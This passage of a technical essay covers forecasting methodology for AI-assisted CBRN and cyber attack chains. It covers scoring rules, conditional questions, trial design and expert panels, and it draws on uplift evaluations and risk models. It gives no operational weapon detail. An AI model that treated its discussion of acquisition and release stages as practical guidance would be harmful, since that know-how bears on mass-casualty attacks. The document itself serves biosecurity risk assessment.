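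Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for rare events. Suppose an attack succeeds after one forecaster gave it 1 in 1,000 and another gave it 1 in 10,000. Their Brier scores are 0.998 and 0.9998, which are almost the same, but their logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −9.2. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences. Under logarithmic scoring, anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only answers from 0.1% to 99.9%. That limit rules out a whole-chain answer of 1 in 10,000, but a forecaster can still express it with four stage answers of 10%.

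### Questions that may be called off

A question about whether an attacker who succeeds at planning will also succeed at acquisition has no outcome if the attacker fails at planning. Organisers void the question, so it doesn't affect anyone's score.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out this idea. *Discovering Early de Finetti's Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* (Baratgin, 2021) traces it to a manuscript of September 1928, several years earlier than historians had thought. De Finetti's example was a bet that a coin will show heads if he throws it. If he never throws it, he cannot claim to have won. In lectures in 1932, he used a bet on which team will win a football match, with the bet void if they draw. He gave conditional statements a third value, besides true and false, for cases where the condition fails.

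Ordinary logic has only two values, true and false, and it counts "if A then B" as true whenever A is false. "If this attacker passes planning, they will pass acquisition" would therefore be true of every attacker who fails at planning. In the invented population, where one attacker in ten is skilled, it would be true of 90% of attackers, although only 43% of those who pass planning also pass acquisition.

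Metaculus uses called-off questions in its conditional pairs. A pair links two existing yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child, and asks for the probability of the child if the parent resolves "yes" and if it resolves "no". Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of whether the market value of Alphabet, which owns Google, would fall below $1 trillion if the search engine Bing reached 5% of the market, and if it did not. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition came true and, under its general rules, annuls the other. It has a separate verdict, "ambiguous", for questions where nobody can establish what happened, and does not score those either.

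Organisers could build a four-stage chain from three such pairs, but the "if no" half of each pair would be useless. An attacker who fails at planning cannot pass acquisition in the sense the chain requires, so every sensible forecaster would enter the minimum of 0.1%. Metaculus's Baseline score gives 0 for answering 50% and 100 for a perfect answer, and it would give each of these forecasters 99.9 points whenever the attacker failed the earlier stage. Organisers should leave those halves out if they want to learn anything from the totals.

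Calling off a question when the attacker doesn't reach its stage gives forecasters no reason to misreport. Their expected score is the chance that the attacker reaches the stage multiplied by their expected score if that happens, and the best answer is the same whatever that chance is. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) contains the general result, which shows how to build a proper rule for one variable given the observed value of another. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) adds that a sum of proper scores is also proper. The sum is strictly proper if each score is strictly proper and the forecasts together determine the probability of every combination of outcomes, as the conditional probabilities of a chain do.

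Even a question that isn't called off can take decades to score. McCaslin and colleagues' four best questions about AI and human extinction are on Metaculus as conditional pairs, in a series that runs until 2100. If a condition comes true by 2030, forecasters may still wait another 70 years for a score.

### The score for a whole path

When organisers use logarithmic scores, the stage scores add up to something meaningful. Let q₁ to q₄ be a forecaster's conditional stage probabilities, and suppose the attacker passes planning and acquisition but fails at production. The organisers call off the deployment question, and the other three scores add up to:

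ln q₁ + ln q₂ + ln(1 − q₃) = ln[q₁ × q₂ × (1 − q₃)]

By the chain rule, the expression in square brackets is the probability the forecaster gave to this path, in which the attacker passes two stages and then fails the third. The same holds for any other path, because each stage reached contributes one factor to the product and stages not reached contribute none. If the attacker passes all four stages, the total is the logarithm of the forecaster's probability for the whole attack.

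*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) derives the same sum for a list of unrelated questions, assuming the events are independent. A chain does not need that assumption because each forecast is conditional on the earlier results.

The table shows every path for a forecaster who gives 0.17, 0.43, 0.71 and 0.79, the correct answers for the invented population.

| Path | Questions scored | Probability given to the path | Total logarithmic score |
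|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at planning | 1 | 0.8300 | −0.19 |
| Fails at acquisition | 2 | 0.0969 | −2.33 |
| Fails at production | 3 | 0.0212 | −3.85 |
| Fails at deployment | 4 | 0.0109 | −4.52 |
| Completes the attack | 4 | 0.0410 | −3.19 |

For the attacker who fails at production, the three scores are −1.77, −0.84 and −1.24, which add up to −3.85, or ln 0.0212.

The total depends heavily on which path the attacker takes, so it makes sense to compare forecasters only on the same attempts. A forecaster who skips a question would score zero on it, better than anyone who answered honestly. Metaculus's Peer score avoids this by giving each forecaster the average difference between their logarithmic score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. If the same people answer every question, a forecaster's Peer scores for the stages add up to 100 times the average difference between the logarithm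 of their path probability and everyone else's.

A stage question with a 12-month limit can resolve "yes" in any month but usually resolves "no" only at the end. If organisers averaged scores only up to the moment of resolution, a forecaster could exploit this by answering close to 100% at first, when the question can only resolve "yes", and lowering the answer later. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the whole scheduled period and scoring the time after an early resolution as zero.

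### Brier scores depend on how the chain is cut

Brier scores do not combine this way. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, predict the first two stages, and the attacker passes both. The organisers could have asked one question per stage or a single question on whether the attacker would pass both.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Acquisition, given planning | 0.60 | 0.40 |
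| Both stages | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Brier score, two questions | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Brier score, one question | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Logarithmic score, two questions | −1.02 | −0.97 |
| Logarithmic score, one question | −1.02 | −0.97 |

Ana wins under the Brier score if the organisers ask two questions, and Ben wins if they ask one, even though neither changes their beliefs. Under the logarithmic score, Ben wins in both cases because he gave a higher probability to what happened.

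Smith and Bickel (2020), in *Additive Scoring Rules for Discrete Sample Spaces*, show that this is a general problem. Under some common rules, the ranking of forecasters can depend on whether organisers add up scores for separate questions or score the joint forecast. They prove that only the logarithmic score always gives the same total both ways. Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, derives the logarithmic score by requiring that a rule be additive, strictly proper and dependent only on what was observed.

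The Brier score is still proper for a chain, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true probabilities. It also limits the damage from one bad answer, since no question can add more than 1 point to the penalty. Molly (2025), a Metaculus employee who dislikes Brier scores, concedes in the post *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* that the two rules often give similar results in practice. But the winner of a forecasting contest shouldn't depend on whether someone chose to divide the attack into four stages or six, and under the Brier score it can.

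### How few forecasts get a score

Every attempt tests the planning forecast, but most attempts end before they can test the others. In the invented population, 17% of attackers reach acquisition, 7.3% reach production and 5.2% reach deployment. It therefore takes about 19 attempts, on average, to score one deployment forecast. After 19 attempts there is a 36% chance that nobody has reached deployment, and it takes 56 attempts to have a 95% chance that at least one attacker has.

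It's also very hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones by their scores. A forecaster who answers 0.17 for every stage underestimates the chance of a successful attack by a factor of 49. Yet this forecaster gets the same score as the correct forecaster in the path table whenever an attacker fails at planning, which happens 83% of the time. When the attacker fails at acquisition or production, the 0.17 forecaster gets the better score, because low answers score well when attackers fail. The correct forecaster scores better only if the attacker reaches deployment. The gain is then large, as much as 3.89 (ln 49) for a completed attack, and over many attempts the correct forecaster wins by an average of 0.13 per attempt. But after 19 attempts, there is still at least a 36% chance that the other forecaster will be level or ahead.

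The same scarcity weakens the incentive to think hard about the later stages. A forecaster who believes the right probability for deployment is 0.79 but enters 0.5 to save effort expects to lose 0.18 if the question is live. The chance of that is 5.2%, so the overall expected loss is only 0.009. Doing the same for planning would give an expected loss of 0.24, about 25 times as much. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a similar complaint about an older Metaculus points system, which was proper but did not give people the right reasons to put in effort or to choose which questions to answer.

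Organisers could multiply the deployment score by 19 to make up for this, and the rule would remain proper if they fixed the weight in advance. But the correct forecaster would then lose about 30 points on a single failed deployment, more than three times their expected total loss on planning over 19 attempts, so one chance failure could decide the contest. The weighted scores would also no longer add up to the logarithm of the path probability.

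A better remedy is to score each skill tier separately. Of the skilled attackers, 51% reach deployment, so scoring one deployment forecast takes two attempts on average. Only 1 in 1,000 novices get that far. Organisers can therefore learn fairly quickly whether forecasts about skilled attackers are accurate, but they have almost no hope of testing a deployment forecast about novices.

These numbers should also limit claims about calibration. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Bröcker (2008) shows in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* that strictly proper scores split into a part that measures calibration and a part that measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. His result covers questions with any finite number of outcomes, so it applies to the five paths of a chain as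 well as to single stages.

With 100 attempts, the organisers would score about 100 planning forecasts, 17 for acquisition, 7 for production and 5 for deployment. A chart that pooled all of them would be 77% planning and 4% deployment, so a forecaster could look well calibrated on it while being badly wrong about deployment. Five outcomes are also weak evidence, since four passes out of five would happen 41% of the time if the true rate were 0.79 and 26% if it were 0.6. Forecasters and organisers should report calibration separately for each stage, with the number of outcomes beside it.

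### Scoring forecasts of a trial's success rate

So far, each forecast has been about whether one attacker passes. In a trial, forecasters usually predict the percentage of participants who pass, and they need to express how unsure they are about it. One way is to give quantiles, such as a median and a value they think the result has only a 5% chance of exceeding.

The standard quantile score charges a forecaster for the distance between each quantile and the result, at different rates for results above and below it. For a quantile at level t, with forecast q and result x:

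Loss = t × (x − q) if x is above q, and (1 − t) × (q − x) if x is below q

For a median, t is 0.5, so the loss is half the distance between the forecast and the result. For a 95th percentile, each percentage point of distance adds 0.95 to the loss if the result is above the forecast but only 0.05 if it is below, so a forecaster does best by choosing a value that the result will exceed 5% of the time.

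Parry and colleagues used scores of this kind to rank forecasters on 12 questions about the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with AI would complete the three core tasks, and 5.2% did. For the group without AI, the median forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%. Under the formula above, someone who gave both median forecasts would lose 10.9 points for the group with AI and 2.7 for the group without. A forecaster who overrates novices will probably get most of the 12 questions wrong in the same direction, so the questions are not independent tests.

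A rate question also lets forecasters express uncertainty about how hard an attack is, which a question about one attacker does not. Someone who thinks an attack is equally likely to be easy (a 90% success rate) or hard (10%) must answer 0.5 for a single attacker. For a large trial, they can set their low quantile near 10% and their high quantile near 90%, and the result will show which view was right.

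Trials also reduce the problem of called-off questions. Metaculus allows a conditional question to have a yes-or-no parent and a numerical child, so organisers could ask what share of participants will pass acquisition if at least 20 pass planning. With 200 people in the arm and a planning pass rate of 17%, about 34 would pass, so the condition would almost certainly be met. But only about ten of the 200 would reach deployment. In the trial that Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted, 153 people took part and four or five in each arm completed all three tasks, so the success rate at any further stage would have rested on four or five results per arm.

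### When a forecaster's answers contradict each other

Organisers can compare a forecaster's stage answers with their answer to question 10, the whole-chain question, before any outcome is known. A mismatch matters because, as de Finetti showed in 1937, a person whose conditional probabilities break the chain rule will accept bets that lose money whatever happens.

Suppose that a forecaster gives planning 0.5 and gives the remaining stages together 0.3 if the attacker passes planning. The product is 0.15, but the forecaster answers 0.25 for the whole chain. An opponent can bet against them at their own odds:

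1. The opponent sells the forecaster a ticket for 0.25 that pays 1 if the attack succeeds.
2. The opponent spends 0.15 on a ticket from the forecaster that pays 0.30 if the attacker passes planning.
3. If the attacker passes planning, the opponent spends that 0.30 on a ticket from the forecaster that pays 1 if the attack succeeds. If not, this last bet is off.

If the attacker fails at planning, the opponent has collected 0.25 and spent 0.15. If the attacker passes planning but fails later, the opponent receives 0.30 and pays it out again. If the attack succeeds, the opponent receives 1 and pays 1. In every case the forecaster loses 0.10, the difference between 0.25 and 0.15.

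A similar theorem holds for scores. If someone's probabilities for a set of events contradict each other, then under any continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, some consistent set would score better whatever happens. For example, a forecaster might give 0.2 to passing planning and 0.3 to completing the whole attack, even though completing it requires passing planning. Answering 0.25 to both would give a lower total Brier score whether the attacker failed at planning, failed later or succeeded. The theorem doesn't determine which of their opinions the forecaster should give up.

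If the organisers cannot ask a forecaster about a mismatch, they can assume that each answer contains a small error and find the consistent set of probabilities nearest to the answers given. For example, the forecaster in the model set of questions gave stage answers that multiply to 0.012 but put the whole chain at 0.05. If all five answers are equally error-prone on a logarithmic scale, the nearest consistent set multiplies each stage answer by 1.33 and puts the whole chain at 0.038. This is much closer to the direct answer because the product accumulates four errors and the direct answer contains only one. If the organisers think the direct answer is twice as error-prone as each stage answer, the estimate for the whole chain is 0.024.

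This adjustment works only if the errors are random. A forecaster who gives the unconditional rate of 0.17 for every stage and the correct 0.041 for the whole chain has made the same mistake at three stages in a row. The nearest consistent set of forecasts then puts the whole chain at 0.019, less than half the true figure. A short conversation with the forecaster would have fixed this better than any formula.

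Molly treats the contradictions as information. In her example, someone first gives an event a 10% chance, then thinks about a related event and how much it matters, and the new numbers imply 13%. Her method lets the two figures differ, because the shift shows that the related event was worth thinking about. Organisers of a chain could likewise ask the whole-chain question before and after the stage questions, and keep both answers.

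The order of the questions also matters because a forecaster who answers the stages first may multiply those answers to get the whole-chain answer, and will then pass the consistency check however bad the stage answers are. For example, four stage answers of 0.17 are consistent with a whole-chain answer of 0.0008.

A group's combined forecasts can be inconsistent even when each member's forecasts are consistent. The two experts each put the whole chain at 0.09, but their averaged stage answers multiplied to 0.25. Metaculus's community prediction can be inconsistent in the same way because the platform takes the median separately for each question.

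A shared market avoids this because it keeps a single set of probabilities for all the paths. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a market in which anyone can change the current forecast and receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. Suppose a trader raises the probability that an attacker passes production, given success at planning and acquisition, from 0.71 to 0.80. Under the logarithmic rule, the trader gains 0.12 if the attacker passes production, loses 0.37 if the attacker fails there, and gets nothing if the attacker never reaches it. The market's probability of a complete attack automatically rises from 0.041 to 0.046.

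Hanson proves that a trade like this doesn't change the probability of the condition, which here is passing planning and acquisition. He also proves that only the logarithmic rule guarantees this when there are three or more outcomes. Someone who knows about production can therefore trade on that knowledge without changing the group's forecast for planning. Hanson warns that the calculations can become unmanageable when a market covers many combinations of events, but a four-stage chain has only five paths.

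## What is left of the chain when a stage cannot be resolved?

A forecast can only be scored against an outcome, and some stages of an attack chain never produce one that organisers can use. A stage may go unobserved, because people who try to acquire a weapon and fail rarely announce it. Somebody may know the result but withhold it for security reasons. The question may also depend on a condition that nobody is allowed to create. For example, a trial can never meet the condition "if the attacker has completed production", because no organiser can have people build a real weapon to find out how many of them could deploy it.

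### What people have observed at each stage

Planning is the easiest stage to test, because experts can assess a written plan without anyone carrying it out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Amazon in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for simulated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Some used an unreleased AI model and others only a search engine. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which group had written them, and confirmed a material benefit from AI only for radiological plans.

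So planning can be resolved, with two reservations. The organisers assigned each participant a weapon, a target and a character to play, so the test did not cover choosing an aim, which a real attacker could easily get wrong. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings are opinions about whether the plans would work.

Acquisition is mostly unobserved, and some of what people know about it is secret. Righetti uses a database of 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 succeeded. Among lone individuals seeking biological agents, 10 of 48 succeeded. He suspects that the database misses many failures, partly because American police forces do not have to report the plots they stop. For one poison, the public record shows about 0.3 incidents a year, but some experts he interviewed think more than 10 people a year intend to use it. If the missing cases were all failed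 attempts, a success rate calculated from the public record for this poison would be about 30 times too high.

Red teams (testers who play the attacker) have tested acquisition more directly by trying to get past sellers' screening, but their results are private. When FRI asked experts what share of science graduates could obtain one controlled material if the law did not require screening, the median answer was 10%. A large cluster of experts gave much higher figures, and some cited the private tests. Outsiders can't tell how much of this disagreement comes from differences in judgement and how much from having read different documents.

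Evidence on the production stage comes from a laboratory trial run by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict its results. The trial found no significant benefit from AI. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reports from the participants' transcripts that the AI models often gave incorrect advice. The organisers supplied all the laboratory materials, so participants did not have to complete the planning or acquisition stages first.

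Nobody can test deployment of a biological or chemical weapon. Gupta and colleagues write that "we cannot and must not permit execution of attack plans outside a controlled sandbox", and call this an irreducible property of the research. History doesn't help much either, because nobody has yet caused an epidemic deliberately. Some opinions on this stage are also unpublished. Righetti leaves out his interviewees' discussion of how an attacker might release a pathogen, and offers further detail on the chance of an epidemic only to some decision-makers.

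Cyberattacks are different because they can be tested in a sandbox, the simulated company network that Anterola and colleagues rely on. But every run starts from the same fixed entry point, so the attacker is given the first step, much as Active Site gave out materials. The result also depends on the computing budget. Raising it tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a resolution rule has to specify the budget. GPT-5.5 completed two of ten runs, which is compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

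### Giving everyone the materials

If Active Site had recruited the invented population, in which one person in ten is skilled, and had given everyone the materials for production, 17% of participants would have succeeded. But the success rate required for the chain is that of a different group of people.

| Who attempts production | Share who are skilled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with materials supplied | 10% | 0.17 |
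| Those who would have acquired the materials themselves | 47% | 0.43 |
| Those who would also have passed planning | 88% | 0.71 |

Statisticians call the first row intervening and the other two conditioning. Conditioning on acquisition means looking only at the people who managed it, while intervening means giving the materials to everybody, including those who would have failed to acquire them. In Judea Pearl's notation, P(production | acquisition) is 0.43 and P(production | do(acquisition)) is 0.17. The materials are the same in both cases, but the first probability is higher because people who manage to acquire them are more likely to be skilled.

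An organiser who put the trial's 0.17 into the chain in place of 0.71 would get 0.98% for the whole attack instead of 4.1%, about four times too low. The 0.17 applies if an accomplice supplied everybody, in which case 5.2% of all attackers would complete the chain. Forecasters can easily confuse the two cases, because "if the attacker has the materials" could mean either. For the chain, "among attackers who have acquired the materials" is clearer.

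Giving participants the materials can also make production look too easy. People who acquire their own spend time and money, may end up with worse materials, and may have attracted attention. A trial that supplies everything removes these handicaps, so its success rate could overstate how often its participants would succeed with materials they had to acquire themselves, and still understate how often the people the chain is about would succeed.

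One way around the problem is to test acquisition first, with a harmless stand-in, and then give everyone the materials whatever their result. The organisers can then report the production rate for all participants and separately for those who passed the acquisition test. The second rate is less precise because it is based on fewer people. With 77 people in an arm, as in Active Site's trial, and participants drawn from the invented population, about 13 would pass the acquisition test and 5 or 6 of those would succeed at production.

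The other way is to reorder the chain. The chain rule works in any order, provided that passing a stage means the attacker would succeed if given the chance to attempt it. Production can then come first, where its unconditional rate is the correct one, and the other three stages follow, conditional on being able to produce. In the invented population this gives 0.17 × 0.24 = 0.041, the same total as before.

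Righetti first estimates who could produce a virus in a working laboratory with no interference, and then who among those people would overcome the real-world obstacles. Reviewers of an early draft pointed out that the two abilities are probably correlated. His evidence suggested that about 20% of novices in general would overcome the obstacles, and he uses 26% for novices who could do the laboratory work.

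That is an increase by a factor of 1.3. In the invented population the equivalent factor is 4.6, because 24% of the attackers capable of production would pass the other three stages, compared with 5.2% of all attackers. His 1.3 still looks small, even though the invented population is more extreme than his and he already separates people with biology doctorates from everyone else.

### What a broken chain still gives

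Suppose a study resolves planning and acquisition but nothing later. In the invented population, 7.3% of attackers pass both stages without AI, and 13.6% do so with the planning aid. The chance of a completed attack therefore cannot be above 7.3% without AI or above 13.6% with it. (The true figures are 4.1% and 4.2%.)

Each further stage that resolves can lower this limit but never raise it. A low limit may be enough to make a decision. If only 1 attacker in 1,000 got through the first two stages with AI, and 50 people a year made the attempt, the expected number of successful attacks would be at most 0.05 a year, however much AI helped with the later stages. The limit can also show that a forecast was wrong, even though the whole-chain question will never resolve. For example, a forecast of a 10% chance of success for the whole chain without AI was too high if only 7.3% pass acquisition.

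The same results put no limit on the uplift ratio. Let E be the share of attackers who pass the resolved stages, and F the chance that those people pass the rest. Then:

Uplift = (E with AI / E without AI) × (F with AI / F without AI)

The first ratio is known to be 13.6/7.3, or 1.86, but the second could be anything from zero upwards, so the uplift could be too. If AI never causes anyone to fail, the uplift is at least 1 but still has no upper limit. If a forecaster knows only that F lies between 0.05 and 0.6 in each arm, the uplift could be anywhere from 0.16 to 22. The true second ratio is 0.55, so the early uplift almost vanishes by the end of the chain.

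Uplift expressed as a difference does have a limit, though a weak one. AI can add at most 13.6 percentage points here, because the AI arm's overall success rate cannot exceed 13.6%.

These limits assume that everyone must pass the stage as tested. If the test allows only one route and real attackers have others, it may underestimate how many get through. With a sample of only 60 participants, the true pass rate could be as high as 5% even if none of them passes. Volunteers in a trial may also be less determined than real attackers.

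### Building a bridge from a trial to an attack

The most common fix is to resolve a proxy and then ask forecasters how likely the real outcome would be given each possible proxy result. Forecasts of the proxy are scored, but the estimates that link it to the real outcome, called the bridge, usually are not.

Righetti builds his bridge from six factors, which he multiplies to get expected deaths per year from epidemics caused by lone attackers or groups of up to five:

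Deaths per year = people with the means × share able to produce a virus × share of those who overcome the other obstacles × share who try in a given year × chance that a release becomes an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

An epidemic here means more than 10,000 deaths. He estimates the first four factors for three groups. Arrows in the table show changes if AI passes two hypothetical tests. In one, a randomised trial finds that AI allows an extra 10% of science graduates to complete the whole laboratory procedure within three months. In the other, a panel of judges gives AI-assisted attack plans an average of 7 out of 9, compared with an earlier score of 3.5 for teams using only the internet.

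| Factor | People with laboratory doctorates in biology | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to produce a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Overcome the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For the doctorate holders without AI, 150,000 × 0.2 × 0.67 × 0.3 per million gives 0.006 attacks a year. Adding the other two groups brings the total to 0.008. Multiplying by the 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic gives an annual risk of about 0.16%, and the same calculation with AI gives 1.14%. Righetti's own figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, come from simulations that also account for the uncertainty in each factor. He assumes an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, taken from natural pandemics.

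Doctorate holders are a tiny minority of people in the model but account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI. With AI, science graduates account for 60% of the risk. The trial measures only one number in the table, the graduates' rise from 1% to 11%. The next table shows the results of making Righetti's changes one after another, using the point estimates.

| Changes made so far | Annual risk of an epidemic |
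|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' production rises from 1% to 11% (the trial result) | 0.47% |
| Production also rises in the other two groups | 0.69% |
| Graduates and others also become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

Righetti concludes that AI multiplies the risk by seven. The trial result alone roughly triples it, which is about a third of the total increase. The rest comes from Righetti's judgement that AI good enough to help graduates would also help everyone else, and that more people would try once success looked more likely. Both assumptions are reasonable, but a forecaster could accept the trial result and reject them.

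The planning result does not change the calculation. Righetti assumes that AI would help people overcome the other obstacles, that people who could produce a virus only with AI would be less capable than those who could do it alone, and that these two effects roughly cancel. He is right to expect both effects, but he is guessing that they cancel, and the risk estimate depends on that guess. If the 26% became 20% with AI, the annual risk would be about 0.9%, and if it became 50%, about 2.0%.

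Righetti's summary tables also label this factor as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but he multiplies by it as the share who get through, so anyone reusing the model should check which meaning applies.

Eleven reviewers filled in the same model. The six experts' median risk rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, a threefold increase, much smaller than the one Righetti got from the same two test results. Some reviewers' 90% ranges for the same factor did not overlap. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning before answering, so the broad agreement between their medians and his is weaker evidence than it looks. The summary on GovAI's web page mistakenly gives the reviewers' medians as Righetti's own conclusion.

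FRI links trial results directly to outbreak risk, without a separate factor for each stage in between. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine that somebody repeated Active Site's trial in 2026 with newer AI models, and to estimate how likely a large human-caused outbreak would be in 2028 given each of several possible results. An outbreak counted as large if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

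| Participants with AI who complete the core tasks | Median forecast of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the 25% case, 5% of the participants without AI succeeded. The three points lie almost on a straight line, with each extra percentage point of success in the trial adding about 0.02 percentage points to the risk. At zero success, the line would give a risk of about 0.2%, which is presumably the risk that forecasters attribute to skilled attackers and laboratory accidents.

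Organisers can use the curve to estimate outbreak risk, which won't resolve, from a forecast that will. FRI's forecasters expected 7% of participants with AI to succeed if the trial took place again in 2026, and 11% in 2030. On the curve, these correspond to outbreak risks of about 0.34% and 0.42%. If a new trial took place and 20% succeeded, organisers could raise the estimate to 0.6% without a new survey.

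Righetti adds 0.9 points of risk for 10 extra points in a trial, and FRI's forecasters add 0.4 for 20, so his increase per trial point is more than four times as large. The outcomes differ, since FRI's includes accidents and requires ten times as many deaths. The trials also differ, because Righetti's graduates complete the whole procedure, while Active Site's novices attempted three parts of it. Asked separately, most of FRI's respondents thought success at those parts was strongly correlated with being able to complete a full procedure, but they saw a weaker link to outbreaks. The doubt is therefore mainly about what happens after production, which no trial can settle.

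The respondents also disagreed far more about the baseline risk than about how much AI would raise it. In the first survey, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents put it at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more. Those two groups differed by a factor of at least 200, which is much larger than a doubling. After learning the actual trial results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

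This last comparison suggests a partial test of any bridge. Organisers can ask forecasters for the curve before a trial, then check whether their forecasts follow it once the result is known. This tests whether forecasters reason the way they said they would, though it can't show that their reasoning is right.

### Experts as the resolvers

Organisers can also define the outcome as a panel's verdict, such as the average chance of success that experts will give to plans written with AI. Such a question will resolve within weeks. Gupta and colleagues show how to run a panel carefully. Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or security rated each plan without knowing whether AI had helped, giving a probability of success for each stage and for the whole chain. If two raters differed by 30 percentage points or more, another expert joined them.

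The whole-chain rating is valuable because organisers can compare it with the product of the stage ratings. However, the published definition of a stage's likelihood of success does not mention the earlier stages, so a rater could either assume that they had succeeded or judge each stage on its own. A panel that resolves a chain should have written instructions on whether to assume that the earlier stages succeeded.

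The rules for using the ratings also suit high probabilities better than low ones. If one expert gives a stage 1% and another gives it 20%, nobody steps in because they are only 19 points apart, but that stage alone would make their products differ by a factor of 20. Gupta and colleagues count a benefit from AI as material only if it is at least 10% of the scale, so raising a plan's chance of success from 2% to 10% would not count, even though the chance would be five times as high. A panel judging unlikely attacks should compare ratios rather than differences.

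Poor wording can distort a forecast as much as an arithmetic error. One of their measures is called "evasion likelihood" but is defined as the probability that security forces would stop the attacker. A forecaster who relied on the name would estimate the probability of the opposite outcome.

The main problem with having an expert panel resolve a stage is that forecasters end up predicting the panel's answer. If the experts are wrong, the forecaster who shares their mistake gets the best score. This could easily happen with production. The 17 virologists in FRI's survey expected 30% of Active Site's participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it, several times the real figures. If a panel with the same views had resolved that question instead of the trial, forecasts that made the same error would have scored best.

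Panels also take a lot of work. Because one group revised its plans with AI on a second day, Gupta's experts had about 700 plans to rate. They rated each plan four to six times, for a total of roughly 3,000 to 4,000 ratings.

If test results on acquisition are withheld, a panel with access to them could resolve the question from the actual results and publish only the scores. However, a score on a single question reveals the outcome. A forecaster who answered 0.2 and receives a logarithmic score of −1.61 knows that the answer was "yes". The panel could instead publish totals over many questions, which would protect the secret but prevent forecasters from seeing where they went wrong.

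### Scoring forecasters against each other

Peer-based scoring does not need an outcome. In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide forecasters into groups that cannot communicate, and score each person on how close their forecast is to another group's median. Organisers hope that forecasters will think carefully about the question because that is the easiest way to predict what another careful group will conclude.

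The weakness is that forecasters earn the full reward for agreeing even if they are all wrong. Suppose they are asked what fraction of the invented attackers who reach deployment will succeed. The right answer is 0.79, but forecasters who forget the condition will answer 0.17. If both groups forget it, those who answer 0.17 get a perfect score, while a lone forecaster who answers 0.79 gets the worst score and learns to answer 0.17 next time.

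Reciprocal scoring also penalizes experts for using private knowledge. An expert who has read a secret test and believes that 60% of attackers would pass the acquisition stage, but thinks the other group will say 10%, will expect to score best by answering 10%. Useful evidence is most likely to be secret at the acquisition stage, so the method would discourage experts from revealing it where it is needed most.

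The Bayesian truth serum, a related method, is meant to fix this. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30 of 100 experts say that most attackers would pass acquisition, and the geometric mean of the group's predictions for that answer was 10%. Each of the 30 scores ln(0.30/0.10) = 1.10 and the others score ln(0.70/0.90) = −0.25, so an informed minority can score higher than an uninformed majority.

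The theory behind it assumes a large group whose members started from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. Virologists and generalist forecasters do not fit that description well, and most attack-chain surveys have only a few dozen respondents.

A simpler method is to give more weight on the unresolved stages to forecasters who did well on the resolved ones. Parry and colleagues selected the 15 forecasters who had best predicted the trial. This group's median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters. After the results, the medians fell to 0.10% and 0.2%. The choice of forecasters changes the estimate by a factor of two or less, which is mildly reassuring. But people who doubt that novices can do laboratory work will tend to predict both a poor trial result and a low outbreak risk, so accuracy about the trial is only weak evidence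 of accuracy about the risk.

Organisers who use any of these methods should include some questions that will resolve, without telling forecasters which ones. They can then check whether the forecasters who score well against their peers are also accurate on the questions that resolve.

### Leaving the stage unscored

The last option is to publish the forecast for a stage, state that nobody will ever score it, and keep it out of any claim about accuracy. Anterola and colleagues go further for biological attacks, concluding that the evidence is too limited for a quantitative threshold and using their model to identify what evidence is missing.

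This leaves the organisers without a headline number and forecasters without a reward for getting the stage right. Organisers can still pay for effort. Righetti paid his expert reviewers $1,000 each and his superforecasters $400 for about five hours' work, then showed everyone the group's answers and reasons and let them revise.

When a stage cannot be scored, organisers can still report how high its probability would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a regulator would act if attackers with the planning aid had more than a 1% chance of completing an attack. In the resolved stages, 13.6% of these attackers pass planning and acquisition, so the chance exceeds 1% if more than 7.4% of those who pass would go on to complete production and deployment. Two experts who put that figure at 20% and 50% would both advise the regulator to act, although their estimates differ by a factor of 2.5.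 If their estimates were 5% and 10%, the decision would depend on a judgement that nobody can check, and the regulator should know that before acting on either number.

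## What have trials that measured several stages shown?

The Active Site laboratory trial gave the same 153 people several tasks and recorded how many completed all the core ones. Comparing the share who did so with the product of the success rates on each core task directly tests whether success at one task is independent of success at another.

### How the laboratory trial worked

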